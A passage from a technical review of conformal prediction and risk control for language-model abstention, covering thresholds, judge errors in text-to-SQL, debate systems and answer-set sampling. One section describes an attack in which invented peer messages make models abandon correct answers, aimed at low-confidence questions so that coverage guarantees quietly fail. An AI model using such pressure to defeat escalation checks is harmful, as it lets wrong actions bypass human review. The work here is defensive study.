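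The guarantee limits how often the rule picks a bad threshold across all calibration sets, but not how often a threshold is bad once the rule has picked one. With a 5 percent target on CommonsenseQA, the rule picked a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of the 100 splits, and in those the model's average error rate on the test questions was 5.5 percent. A weak model tends to get a threshold only on calibration sets that make it look more accurate than it is.

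### Fixing the answer rate first

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from the other end. The developer chooses an answer rate, say 50 percent, and the method sets the threshold at the matching position in the sorted list of calibration uncertainty scores. The usual ranking argument then guarantees that the system answers at least half of new questions on average. This step uses no labels. The method next computes a lower bound on the share of answers that are right, using Bayes' rule:

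P(right | answers) = P(answers | right) × P(right) / P(answers)

The calibration data give a lower bound for the first factor and an upper bound for the denominator. The remaining term is P(right), the model's true accuracy when it answers every question. Xu and colleagues replace it with c/n, the fraction of the n calibration questions the model got right, and write that exchangeability makes the two equal.

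Exchangeability makes a model's accuracy on the calibration set equal to its true accuracy only on average over calibration sets. A model with a true accuracy of 50 percent will get 55 or more of 100 calibration questions right about 18 percent of the time, and the formula then uses an accuracy that is at least five points too high.

A worked example shows how little protection remains. Suppose the model gets 110 of 199 calibration questions right. At an answer rate of 50 percent, the system answers 100 of them, 75 correctly. The lower bound for the first factor is 75/111, c/n is 110/199, and the upper bound for the denominator is 0.505, so the result is 74.0 percent. The 110 almost cancels out, leaving a "lower bound" only one percentage point below the observed 75 percent. If the true rate were 75 percent, the bound from a calibration set of this size would exceed it more than a third of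 the time. A lower limit with 95 percent confidence would be about 67 percent.

The bound is therefore reasonable as a statement about averages, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of correctness for a developer with one calibration set. Xu and colleagues found that correctness exceeded the bound at every threshold they plotted for Gemma-3-4B on simple factual questions, which is consistent with the bound holding on average.

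They also contribute a better score, which doesn't depend on this bound. Each layer of a language model contains a block, the MLP, that researchers believe stores much of the model's factual knowledge. The score measures how much these blocks contribute to the model's internal representation of the text, how far they rotate it, and whether the result points in a direction typical of correct answers. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines these signals with the token probabilities. For Gemma-3-4B, the AUROC rose from 0.68 with token probabilities alone to 0.83 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 on CommonsenseQA. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers used 80 percent of each dataset to build the score. Averaged over six datasets, 75 percent of the answers given were right.

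### Groups and batches

As with coverage, a system can meet an overall target while making far more errors on one group of questions, and the overall error rate rises if that group becomes more common in use. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10 percent target in up to 47 percent of trials after the mix of groups changed. The paper's method gives each group and subgroup its own threshold and divides δ among them. On a set of science exam questions, this reduced Qwen3-4B's error rate among the answers given from 7.0 to 1.8 percent, but the share of questions answered fell from 85 to 48 percent. An error rate so far below the target suggests that the system withheld many right answers unnecessarily.

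With the single threshold, the error rate also exceeded its target in 11 percent of trials when the mix did not change, although δ was 5 percent. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that their rule tests 100 thresholds at the full δ and keeps the highest that passes, the same shortcut as in Dong and Shinnou's algorithm. Noise in the test sets will also have added some apparent violations.

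Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, control errors across a batch of outputs, such as a day's worth of draft radiology reports. They first train a predictor, on labelled examples, to score how likely an output is to be acceptable, so a high score means confident. For each new output they then compute a p-value from n further labelled examples:

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

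A small p-value means that few bad outputs score as well as the new one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, determines how many of the m new outputs to release. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and releases the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs and 100 new ones, and the target error rate is α = 0.1. Releasing 40 of the new outputs requires the 40th smallest p-value to be at most 0.04, so at most 39 unacceptable calibration outputs can score as high as the lowest-scoring output released. Since 39 is about 4 percent of the calibration set, at most about 4 of the 100 new outputs should be unacceptable and score that high. These would make up about 10 percent of the 40 released outputs, which matches the target.

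The method guarantees a false discovery rate of at most α. This rate is the share of released outputs that are unacceptable, averaged over batches, with a batch that has no releases counted as zero. A system that releases nothing from nine batches in ten, and only unacceptable outputs from the tenth, therefore has a false discovery rate of 10 percent. With batches of a single output, the false discovery rate is the joint error rate, and the procedure reduces to the conformal risk control rule. The method therefore comes close to controlling the error rate among answers only when batches are large and the system regularly releases a fair number of outputs.

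### The least a system must withhold

No calibration method can get around a simple piece of arithmetic, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends doing before any calibration. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and let a be the share of questions on which the system abstains. At best, every withheld answer is a wrong one. The remaining wrong answers then make up a share μ − a of all questions, and the answers given make up 1 − a. To meet the target, the system needs

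μ − a ≤ α(1 − a), and therefore a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

A model that would get 24 percent of questions wrong if it answered them all (μ = 0.24) must abstain on at least 15.6 percent of questions to keep the error rate among the answers it gives at or below α = 0.10. The joint error rate counts wrong answers given as a share of all questions. Keeping it at or below α requires only μ − a ≤ α, where a is the abstention rate, so the minimum is μ − α, or 14 percent. The minimums differ because each withheld answer also reduces the number of answers given. Out of 1,000 questions with 240 wrong answers, withholding 140 of the wrong ones leaves 100 errors, which meets the joint target but is 11.6 percent of the 860 answers given. Withholding 156 leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, just under 10 percent.

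Qwen2.5-72B had an error rate of 24 percent at finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. On Natural Questions, it was wrong 70 percent of the time, so it would have to withhold at least 67 percent of its answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10 percent.

A system can reach the minimum only if its score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays at μ at every threshold, so the system can meet a target below μ only by never answering. Dong and Shinnou's results for CommonsenseQA fall between these extremes. The table uses their figures for a 10 percent target and the Clopper–Pearson bound.

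| Model | Error rate without abstention | Minimum abstention | Actual abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 19.0% | 39.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 27.4% | 86.8% |

The first three models abstained about twice as often as the minimum, and Vicuna-13B abstained three times as often, answering only 13 percent of the questions. Part of the excess comes from the safety margin in the confidence bound, and the rest comes from right and wrong answers having similar scores.

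Kotte also gives a sharper formula for systems that get partial credit for every output. If the loss never exceeds some M below 1, the minimum becomes (μ − α)/(M − α). This made no difference in the study, because complete failures occurred on every task where μ was above the target.

### 716 attempts to certify a threshold

Kotte tested how often a developer could guarantee a target error rate among the answers given. The study used six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. Three datasets involve finding names in text, two contain trivia or search questions, two are multiple-choice exams, and one involves extracting fields from a document into JSON. With up to six confidence scores for each combination of model and dataset, and target error rates of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, there were 716 configurations. For the name and JSON tasks, a partly correct output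 counted as a partial error.

A configuration is certified if, for some threshold, the 90 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is at or below the target. Kotte compared three bounds. The Hoeffding bound certified 51 configurations, or 7 percent. The Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the losses vary little, certified 72. The third method, which certified 80, or 11 percent, treats the calibration examples as a series of bets that the error rate is below the target. It certifies the threshold if the starting stake grows tenfold.

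Almost all the successes came from the JSON task, where the average error rate was only 3 percent.

| Task | Configurations | Certified by Hoeffding | Certified by Bernstein | Certified by betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Names in text | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Outside the JSON task, no method certified a threshold at a target error rate of 5 or 10 percent. In the main run, no certified threshold had an error rate above its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one of the 409 thresholds certified by betting did.

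Kotte explains the failures mainly by the minimum abstention rate, since μ was above the target almost everywhere outside the JSON task. But a minimum above zero means only that a system must abstain on some questions, not that certification is impossible. For Qwen2.5-72B on the humanities exam with a 10 percent target, the minimum was 7.8 percent, so a system could still answer up to 92 percent of the questions.

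The quality of the scores explains more. Self-consistency, a version of the match count, had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82 outside the JSON task. The two scores based on token probabilities stayed close to 0.5 on the name and exam tasks, as did Kotte's version of semantic entropy, which grouped answers by exact wording instead of meaning. Many of the 716 configurations would therefore have failed under any calibration method. Combining the scores improved the ranking slightly but never certified a configuration that the best single score had not.

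The search procedure is another reason. Kotte uses fixed-sequence testing correctly, starting at the strictest threshold where the system answers at least 20 calibration questions and stopping at the first failure. But at a 10 percent target, a threshold needs at least 150 answers to pass with the Hoeffding bound and 49 with the betting method, even if every answer is right. Unless many answers share the top scores, the search therefore fails at its first step and never reaches the thresholds with enough data. Starting at a threshold with more answers would avoid this.

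Kotte also tried a tighter bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, which helped somewhat and certified 94 configurations. It can certify a 10 percent target with 22 answers if all are correct, but one error among the first 30 answers still ends the search. The count of 80 therefore accurately reflects what these procedures achieved but understates what the same models and scores could support. The models are also old and fairly small. Average error rates fell from 49 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 36 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version, so stronger models should be easier to certify.

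The strictness of the correctness judge can matter as much as the model. Qwen2.5-3B had an error rate of 55 percent on TriviaQA in Kotte's study and 16 percent in Dong and Shinnou's. Kotte required an exact match with the reference answer, while Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose sentence similarity to it was at least 0.6. The prompts and questions also differed, but the judge is probably the main cause of the gap. To keep errors to 10 percent of the answers given, the model would have to abstain on at least 50 percent of questions under Kotte's criterion and at least 7 percent under Dong and Shinnou's.

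### Moving a threshold to another dataset

Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a target error rate of 10 percent among the answers given. Thresholds for finding names were calibrated on news text and used on social media or Wikipedia, and thresholds for answering questions were calibrated on TriviaQA and used on Natural Questions. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate exceeded the target, often by a wide margin. On Natural Questions it was between 39 and 56 percent. In the two transfers that met the target, both with Gemma-3-4B, the system answered almost nothing.

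These results show that a threshold can be badly wrong for new data, but they don't isolate the effect of the shift. In the main experiment, Kotte could not certify any threshold for these two tasks at 10 percent even on the original dataset, so the transferred thresholds probably had no valid certificate before the transfer.

Kotte also tested adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for data that change over time. The idea is to adjust the system after every case, making it more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious otherwise. Kotte reports that this failed on 14 of the 16 transfers as well, at all seven step sizes tested. The printed update is

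new λ = old λ + γ(α − e)

Here γ is the step size, and e is the loss if the system answered and zero if it abstained. The system answers when its confidence score is at least λ. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.009, so the system answers more. A right answer or an abstention raises it by 0.001, so the system answers less. Both adjustments go in the wrong direction, and the paper's explanation in words has the same error. The sign may come from Gibbs and Candès's original version, which adjusts the permitted miss rate rather than a confidence threshold. Lowering that rate after a miss makes a system more cautious.

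The results suggest that the program contained the same mistake. When the data for Qwen2.5-3B changed from news to social media, the system abstained on 1 percent of the examples and had an error rate of 53 percent, the same as with no abstention. A correct update would have kept raising the threshold until the joint error rate fell to about 10 percent, which would have taken a few hundred of the 1,287 examples. Instead, the joint error rate stayed between roughly 30 and 67 percent in 11 of the 16 runs. Larger steps should have corrected the threshold faster, but they reduced average abstention from 59 to 26 percent. The 14 failures are therefore not evidence that a correct update would fail.

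The mistake also casts doubt on Kotte's more favourable results. When the data changed gradually, adaptation reduced violations from 15 in 25 configurations to 1. But if a system starts with few errors, the update as printed makes it stricter and stricter until it stops answering, which also removes every violation.

Even with the right sign, this update would control the wrong rate for Kotte's purpose. It counts abstentions as zero loss, so it would steer the joint error rate towards α.

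Kotte's last method does control the error rate among answers while the data change. It keeps a running confidence bound for each threshold and answers only when some threshold's bound is below the target. It had no violations on the 16 transfers, but it gave no answers. With a much looser target of 40 percent, it answered 56 percent of the examples in Ministral-8B's transfer from news to social media, again without a violation.

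To control the error rate among the answers given, the method needs the correct answer to every question, including those on which the system abstained. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee a limit on this rate under arbitrary changes if it receives feedback only on the answers it gives. The first answer after a change may be wrong, which makes the error rate among answers since the change 100 percent.

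## Two cases in which the calibration data misled

A conformal threshold is reliable only if the calibration labels correctly identify wrong answers and the model scores its answers in use the way it did during calibration. Two studies from September 2026 measure what happens when one of these conditions fails.

### Checking a database query by running it

A text-to-SQL system turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and returns the result. A wrong query often returns a plausible table, which is a good reason to let the system abstain.

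Calibrating the abstention threshold requires a way to judge whether the system's query is correct. The usual method runs that query and a reference query written by a person on the benchmark's database, and counts the system's query as correct if the results match. Comparing the text of the two queries would be too strict, because the same request can be written in many ways.

Comparing results on one database can label a wrong query right. Suppose the question asks for everyone called Alice who is at least 34, and the system's query leaves out the age condition. On a database with nobody under 34, both queries return the same names. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed running both queries on many databases. They generated 1,000 random databases and kept a small set that distinguished the reference query from slightly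 altered versions of it. A query has to match the reference on every database in this test suite. A single database had missed 5 percent of the altered versions.

The judge can also label a right query wrong when the reference query contains a mistake. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, found one such mistake in a question that asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy", but the database stores the name with a capital, so the query finds nothing and a system that returns the number is marked wrong. Another question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën. The system converted them to numbers and returned a Mazda.

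A larger test suite doesn't correct a bad reference query, so a system that repeats the reference's mistake passes on every database. Artificial databases can also add errors, for instance by giving one country name several country codes, which wouldn't happen in a real database.

### One threshold, three error rates

Liu and colleagues had four models specialised in SQL write 50 queries for each of 508 questions. They grouped the queries that returned the same result and answered with one from the largest group. The confidence score was the share of queries in that group. They used conformal risk control with α = 0.10 to set the threshold on half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

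The joint error rate averaged between 9.5 and 10.0 percent for the four models, as guaranteed, when the benchmark's own database was used to judge the answers. Judging the same answers with the test suite raised the rate to between 13.0 and 20.0 percent.

For two of the models, two SQL experts then judged every distinct answer from one run. They saw neither the reference queries nor the other judges' verdicts, and they agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong in 97.9 percent of cases. The table gives the joint error rate at the same threshold according to each judge.

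| Model | Benchmark database | Test suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The experts' rate is up to twice the target. For questions the experts found ambiguous, these figures use the test suite's result. Handling those questions differently, or using only one expert's labels, gives a gap of 6 to 12 points between the reported rate and the experts' rate.

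The stricter judge could not safely replace the experts, because it underestimated one model's error rate and overestimated the other's. The experts rejected 18 percent of the XiYan answers that the suite had accepted and only 37 percent of those it had rejected. For Kwai, the figures were 15 and 36 percent.

XiYan's threshold had almost no effect. Without abstention, the model was wrong on only about 10.5 percent of questions according to the benchmark database's labels, so the rule let it answer about 97 percent of them. The experts found about a fifth of all its answers wrong, and abstaining on the remaining 3 percent did not change that rate.

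The score also looked better than it was. Kwai's AUROC was about 0.85 with the benchmark database's labels but 0.63 with the experts'. One reason may be that the same database labelled the answers and grouped the queries used to compute the score. Liu and colleagues tested four group-based scores on all four models, and in all 16 combinations the score did better when the judge that formed its groups also labelled the answers. Scores based on log-probability, which use no database, showed no such pattern.

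Rebuilding the groups and recalibrating with the test suite brought the joint error rate back to about 10 percent as measured by the suite, but the experts still put it at 17.6 percent for XiYan and 12.6 percent for Kwai. Nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining on more questions.

Defective reference queries probably explain part of what remains, since both automatic judges rely on them. Two other experts checked 153 reference queries in a separate audit, and Liu and colleagues estimate from the results that 17.5 percent of the 508 questions have a defective reference query. Both experts worked in the researchers' laboratory and knew the hypothesis. The study covers only one family of benchmarks and only models derived from Qwen, so the size of the gap could be quite different for other benchmarks and models.

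### What the guarantee is about

None of this contradicts the proof behind conformal risk control. Suppose there are 199 calibration questions and α = 0.10. At some threshold the system answers 150 of them, and the judge marks 19 of the answers wrong. The threshold passes, because (19 + 1)/200 = 0.10. A careful person who checks the same 150 answers finds this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
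|---|---|---|
| Really right | 111 | 7 |
| Really wrong | 20 | 12 |

The system gave 32 wrong answers, or 16 percent of the 199 questions. If new questions come from the same source and the same judge labels them, exchangeability holds and so does the guarantee: on average, the judge will mark the system's answer wrong on at most 10 percent of questions. The true rate will be about 16 percent. In general,

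true joint error rate = judged rate + wrongly accepted share − wrongly rejected share

where both shares are fractions of all questions. More calibration questions would only pin down the judged rate more precisely. The hand-checked sample that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used for answer matching can bound the wrongly accepted share, but only if the person checks the answer itself and not just whether it agrees with the reference.

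Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bat-Sheva Einbinder and others that a conformal guarantee still holds under certain kinds of random noise in the labels, and is merely too cautious. For example, if 15 of 150 answers are wrong and the judge reverses a tenth of its verdicts at random, it will accept one or two wrong answers but reject 13 or 14 right ones. The recorded number of errors rises to about 27, so the rule picks a stricter threshold. The benchmark database, by contrast, wrongly accepted more answers than it wrongly rejected for both of the models that the experts checked, so its mistakes did not err on the side of caution.

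When the judge that labels the calibration data is a language model, its error rate can be as large as the target error rate. In *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), GPT-5.4 labelled claims about images, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 86 percent of 372 claims. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes calibrating the judge too. It uses human labels to set a threshold on the judge's uncertainty so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the judge's verdicts is at most α. An uncertain judge first searches the web, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person. A developer who wants calibration labels from such a judge still needs people to label the cases it passes on, because dropping them would make the calibration set easier than the questions the system gets in use.

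### Acting on a debate's last remaining option

In the second study, the labels are right but the scores change. The study tests a rule in *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). That paper's system, Conformal Social Choice, decides when to act on the outcome of a debate between language models.

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer a multiple-choice question over four rounds. After the first round, each model receives a summary of the others' reasoning. In every round, each model gives a probability for each option, and the system averages the three. An option's score is one minus its average probability, so a high score means low confidence. The system sets a threshold by split conformal prediction and removes options that score above it. It then follows the usual policy of acting if one option remains and otherwise escalating to a person,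 who also sees the remaining options.

The rule is meant to catch debates that end in agreement on a wrong answer. The models at first disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 24 percent of these ended that way. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, the models agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of 4,158 questions. With α = 0.05, the system would have escalated 81.9 percent of these wrong agreements because the final prediction set held more than one option. It would also have escalated 31.9 percent of the correct agreements.

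The results behind this average differ widely between subjects. In law, the rule flagged 97.5 percent of wrong agreements, but also 95.9 percent of correct ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4 percent of wrong agreements. A plain cut-off of 0.95 on the highest average probability did nearly as well overall, flagging 79.4 percent of wrong agreements and 26.8 percent of correct ones. The conformal version adds the coverage guarantee and the list of remaining options.

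The guarantee applies to a round chosen beforehand. Wang and colleagues also tested stopping at the first round that leaves one option, which the guarantee does not cover. A wrong option could then be the only one left in any of the four rounds, and with α = 0.05 the chance that at least one of the four sets misses the right answer could be as high as 20 percent.

### Calibrated alone, used in company

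Wang and colleagues compute each round's threshold from calibration questions that the models have debated for the same number of rounds, so the calibration scores already reflect any tendency to give in to the other models. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) instead calibrated models on answers given alone, then showed them six invented messages from supposed peers who all favoured the same wrong option.

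Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from two multiple-choice tests. With one threshold for all four and a target of 90 percent, coverage fell from 90.0 to 73.9 percent. When the invented peers disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94 percent. Coverage dropped more, to 69.8 percent, in a wider test with six models and seven kinds of task.

Llama seemed immune to pressure, with coverage of 99.3 percent, but only because the other three models had made the shared threshold very lenient. The next table gives each model's coverage with its own threshold and how often the model switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

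| Model | Coverage under pressure | Answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 16% |

Confidence did not predict which models would maintain their coverage. Gemma and Qwen gave the correct option nearly the same average probability when they answered alone. Large size did not prevent a drop either, since coverage for Qwen2.5-32B fell to 63 percent.

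These drops are more extreme than they look. Qwen2.5-7B was so often confidently wrong on its own that reaching 90 percent coverage required keeping every option with a probability above about 1 in 8,000. Under pressure, the correct option's probability fell below even that threshold on 39 percent of the questions.

Hu and Su then averaged the four models' probabilities and had the system act only when a single option remained. The system acted on 44.6 percent of questions without pressure but only 9.2 percent under pressure, because most of the sets then held several options. On questions where the peers had turned its top answer from right to wrong, it acted on the wrong answer 12.1 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B alone.

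The 12.1 percent is a share of only the flipped questions, which were about 64 of the 150 test questions, so it amounts to about 8 wrong actions. The system acted on about 14 questions in all, so more than half of its actions were wrong. The joint error rate still stayed below 10 percent because the system rarely acted.

An attacker can also do damage without lowering average coverage much. Hu and Su applied the pressure only to the tenth of questions on which the system reported the least confidence. An attacker can pick out these questions without knowing the right answers. Coverage on them fell from 92.2 to 51.9 percent, while overall coverage fell from 90.1 to 86.0 percent. The drop on the targeted questions is a rough estimate, because each test set had only about 15 of them.

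This shows what could happen if someone took over one participant after calibration, or if a developer calibrated a model alone and later connected it to other models. It does not test Conformal Social Choice as published, which uses newer models and calibrates on debated answers.

### Why reweighting the questions changes nothing

A standard repair for distribution shift is weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. It gives each calibration question x the weight

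w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration)

If tax questions are three times as common in use as in the calibration set, the method counts each tax question's score three times when it picks the threshold. This works when the mix of questions has changed but the model still scores any given question as before.

Under peer pressure, by contrast, the questions are equally common in calibration and use, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. In an illustration by Hu and Su, the rule keeps options with a probability of at least 0.42. The correct option gets 0.55 when the model answers alone and 0.25 after it reads the messages. The calibration set contains only the 0.55, and reweighting cannot change that to 0.25. Knowing which questions the attacker would choose would not help, because a question has the same weight with or without messages.

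If the messages count as part of the input, a question with messages is a new kind of input, and the calibration set has no examples of it to weight more heavily. Collecting some would not solve the problem, because the attacker can write different messages after seeing the operator's estimate of how common each kind is.

### Calibrating under pressure

Calibrating on answers that the models gave after reading the false messages did restore coverage under pressure, to 90.0 percent. The share of flipped questions on which the system acted on a wrong answer fell from 12.1 to 2.6 percent.

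The models conformed to their peers as much as before. The new calibration data only lowered the threshold, so that the system kept options with an average probability of at least 0.009 instead of 0.103. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted by itself on only 3.6 percent of questions. A stricter target (α = 0.05) without the new calibration data reduced the 12.1 percent to 1.9 percent, but the system again acted by itself on few questions (2.6 percent).

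To use the remedy, the operator has to know in advance which questions will come with misleading messages, and needs labelled examples of the model answering under that kind of pressure. An operator who could recognise those questions could also delete the messages and let the model answer alone, which would make the original threshold valid again. If the operator can't recognise them, the lenient threshold could be applied to every question, but this would cause many needless escalations, and the guarantee would cover only pressure like that in the calibration set. Hu and Su suggest mixing examples with various invented messages into the calibration data, but have not yet tested this.

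## Sampling answers until the set contains a good one

A system that is unsure of its answer can return several candidates and let the user choose, rather than abstain. Split conformal prediction does this for multiple-choice questions by scoring every option, but no program can score every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token answers. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach and colleagues therefore calibrate the sampling procedure. The system draws answers from the model one at a time and stops when the set is likely enough to contain an acceptable one.

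The number of answers a system needs to draw depends on how likely each one is to be acceptable. If every draw independently had a 30 percent chance, the probability of having no acceptable answer after seven draws would be 0.7^7, or about 8 percent, so a system with a 10 percent error target could stop there. In practice the chance is unknown and differs from question to question, so the stopping point has to depend on the answers drawn so far.

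Other methods apply conformal prediction while the model is writing. Conformal nucleus sampling calibrates the set of likely next words, but 90 percent coverage of each word gives a much weaker guarantee for a whole answer. If misses were independent, the sets would include every word of a 20-word answer only 12 percent of the time. In 2023, Nicolas Deutschmann and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to beam search, which extends several promising partial texts in parallel.

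### Draw, reject, stop

The procedure uses three thresholds:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is below λ₂. The quality score is the answer's likelihood under the model, adjusted for length, so a high score means high confidence.
3. Reject it if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above λ₁. The measure is ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequences that two texts share.
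4. Otherwise, add it to the set. Stop if the confidence score of the whole set is at least λ₃, and go back to step 1 if not. In any case, stop after 20 draws.

Quach and colleagues tested two confidence scores for the set, the maximum of its answers' quality scores and their sum. In one example that used the sum, the system drafted reports on a chest X-ray. The first two drafts scored about 0.00001 and 0.00002. The third scored 0.005, which took the sum past λ₃, so the system returned all three.

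The set is a success if at least one answer in it is acceptable. During calibration, a correctness judge, which the paper calls the admission function, decides whether an answer is acceptable. For X-rays, the judge is CheXbert, a program that labels a report for 14 conditions. It accepts a draft only if all 14 labels match those of the radiologist's report. It accepted the third draft above, which mentions scarring at the top of the right lung. The radiologist described scarring at the top of both lungs and at the base of the left, but CheXbert's labels do not distinguish left from right.

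The judge for news summaries makes the opposite mistake of rejecting good answers. It requires a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against a summary written by a person. For a story about boat debris found off Oregon, it rejected one summary and accepted another, although both said that the debris probably came from the 2011 Japanese tsunami and posed little environmental threat. Rejecting good answers makes the sets larger than necessary but does not invalidate the guarantee. Quach and colleagues prove that if the judge never accepts a bad answer, the guarantee also holds for answers that are really acceptable.

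### Every setting is a hypothesis

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as a threshold gets stricter, and the loss here may not meet that condition. A higher quality threshold may reject the only acceptable answer, but it also slows the growth of the sum, so the system draws more answers and may find an acceptable one it would otherwise have missed.

Learn Then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Learn then Test* (2021), has no such requirement. It starts from a list of settings, each a combination of the three thresholds, and treats every setting as guilty until proven innocent. The hypothesis to be refuted is that the setting's true miss rate is above α. The developer runs the procedure on n calibration prompts, counts the prompts for which the set has no acceptable answer, and computes

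p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ number of misses)

This is the probability of so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly α. If it is small enough, the setting passes.

With 400 prompts, α = 0.1 and a 5 percent risk of approving a bad setting, a single setting passes if it has at most 29 misses. If the developer tests 100 settings and divides the 5 percent equally among them, the limit falls to 21 misses for each.

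Quach and colleagues avoid most of that penalty. They first use part of the calibration data to find the settings with the best trade-offs between miss rate and efficiency, and rank these by how likely they are to pass. They then apply fixed-sequence testing in that order to the remaining data, so each test can use the full 5 percent.

With 95 percent probability, all the settings that pass meet the target error rate, so the developer may choose any of them, even if they use the same calibration data to choose. The researchers pick the one that best combines small sets with few draws after the first acceptable answer. If no setting passes, the system has no valid thresholds for the task at that target, so either it has to abstain on every prompt or the developer has to accept a higher error rate.

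### X-rays, news stories and trivia

The experiments covered three tasks, with models that are now several years old.

| Task | Model | Condition for an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Image encoder with GPT-2 small | All 14 CheXbert labels match |
| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | Exact match with a reference answer |

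Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was often close to the target and never above it. Choosing the thresholds took about 2,200 to 4,700 labelled examples per split, far more than the few hundred that simpler conformal methods use.

The baseline always took the first k answers and calibrated only k. On the trivia questions, both likelihood-based scores gave sets less than half as large as the baseline's, on average over the range of targets. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were competitive in size, but stopping based on the highest quality score mostly wasted fewer draws. Removing near-duplicates from the baseline's sets made them about as small as those of the other methods, but sampling was still inefficient because the model had to generate the duplicates first.

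Forbidding repeated answers works poorly when answers are short. *Conf-Gen* (2026) tried it on question answering and needed more model calls than ordinary sampling, because the first answer is often right and few other right answers exist.

### Selecting reliable sentences

The set may include bad reports alongside an acceptable one, and even a bad report can contain correct sentences. Quach and colleagues therefore add a separate step that highlights sentences whose confidence score is at least γ. They use Learn Then Test again, this time to limit how often the highlighted sentences include a wrong one. Among the values of γ that pass, they choose the one that highlights the most sentences.

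Calibration applies the step to all 20 draws, although the system often stops earlier. This is safe because if no sentence highlighted in the 20 answers is wrong, none highlighted in a subset of those answers is wrong either. With a 5 percent risk for each step, the guarantees for the set and for the sentences hold together with at least 90 percent probability.

The model's own likelihood is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is correct, because it depends on the text before that sentence. A correct sentence that follows a mistake can receive a low likelihood. Using a separate classifier allowed the system to highlight more sentences. For news, the classifier was trained to decide whether one text implies another. The judge counts a sentence as correct only if it closely resembles one in the human reference, so a true statement that the radiologist left out counts as an error.

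In the X-ray example, the highlighted sentences included "AP and lateral views of the chest", which only names the camera angles, and the more useful finding that the outline of the heart was normal. For a harder X-ray, the system returned five unacceptable reports and highlighted nothing. Highlighting nothing always satisfies the guarantee. Similarly, related methods that remove doubtful claims from a single answer always satisfy their guarantee if they delete everything.

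### What twenty draws may not contain

The thresholds can only select among answers that the model has produced. If 12 percent of prompts yield no acceptable answer in 20 draws, no threshold setting can bring the miss rate below 12 percent or meet a 10 percent target. More calibration data would make the estimate of this limit more precise but would not lower it.

In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on TriviaQA. The table gives the share of questions without an acceptable answer. An answer counts as acceptable only if it and the reference answer imply each other.

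| Model | 5 draws | 10 draws | 15 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

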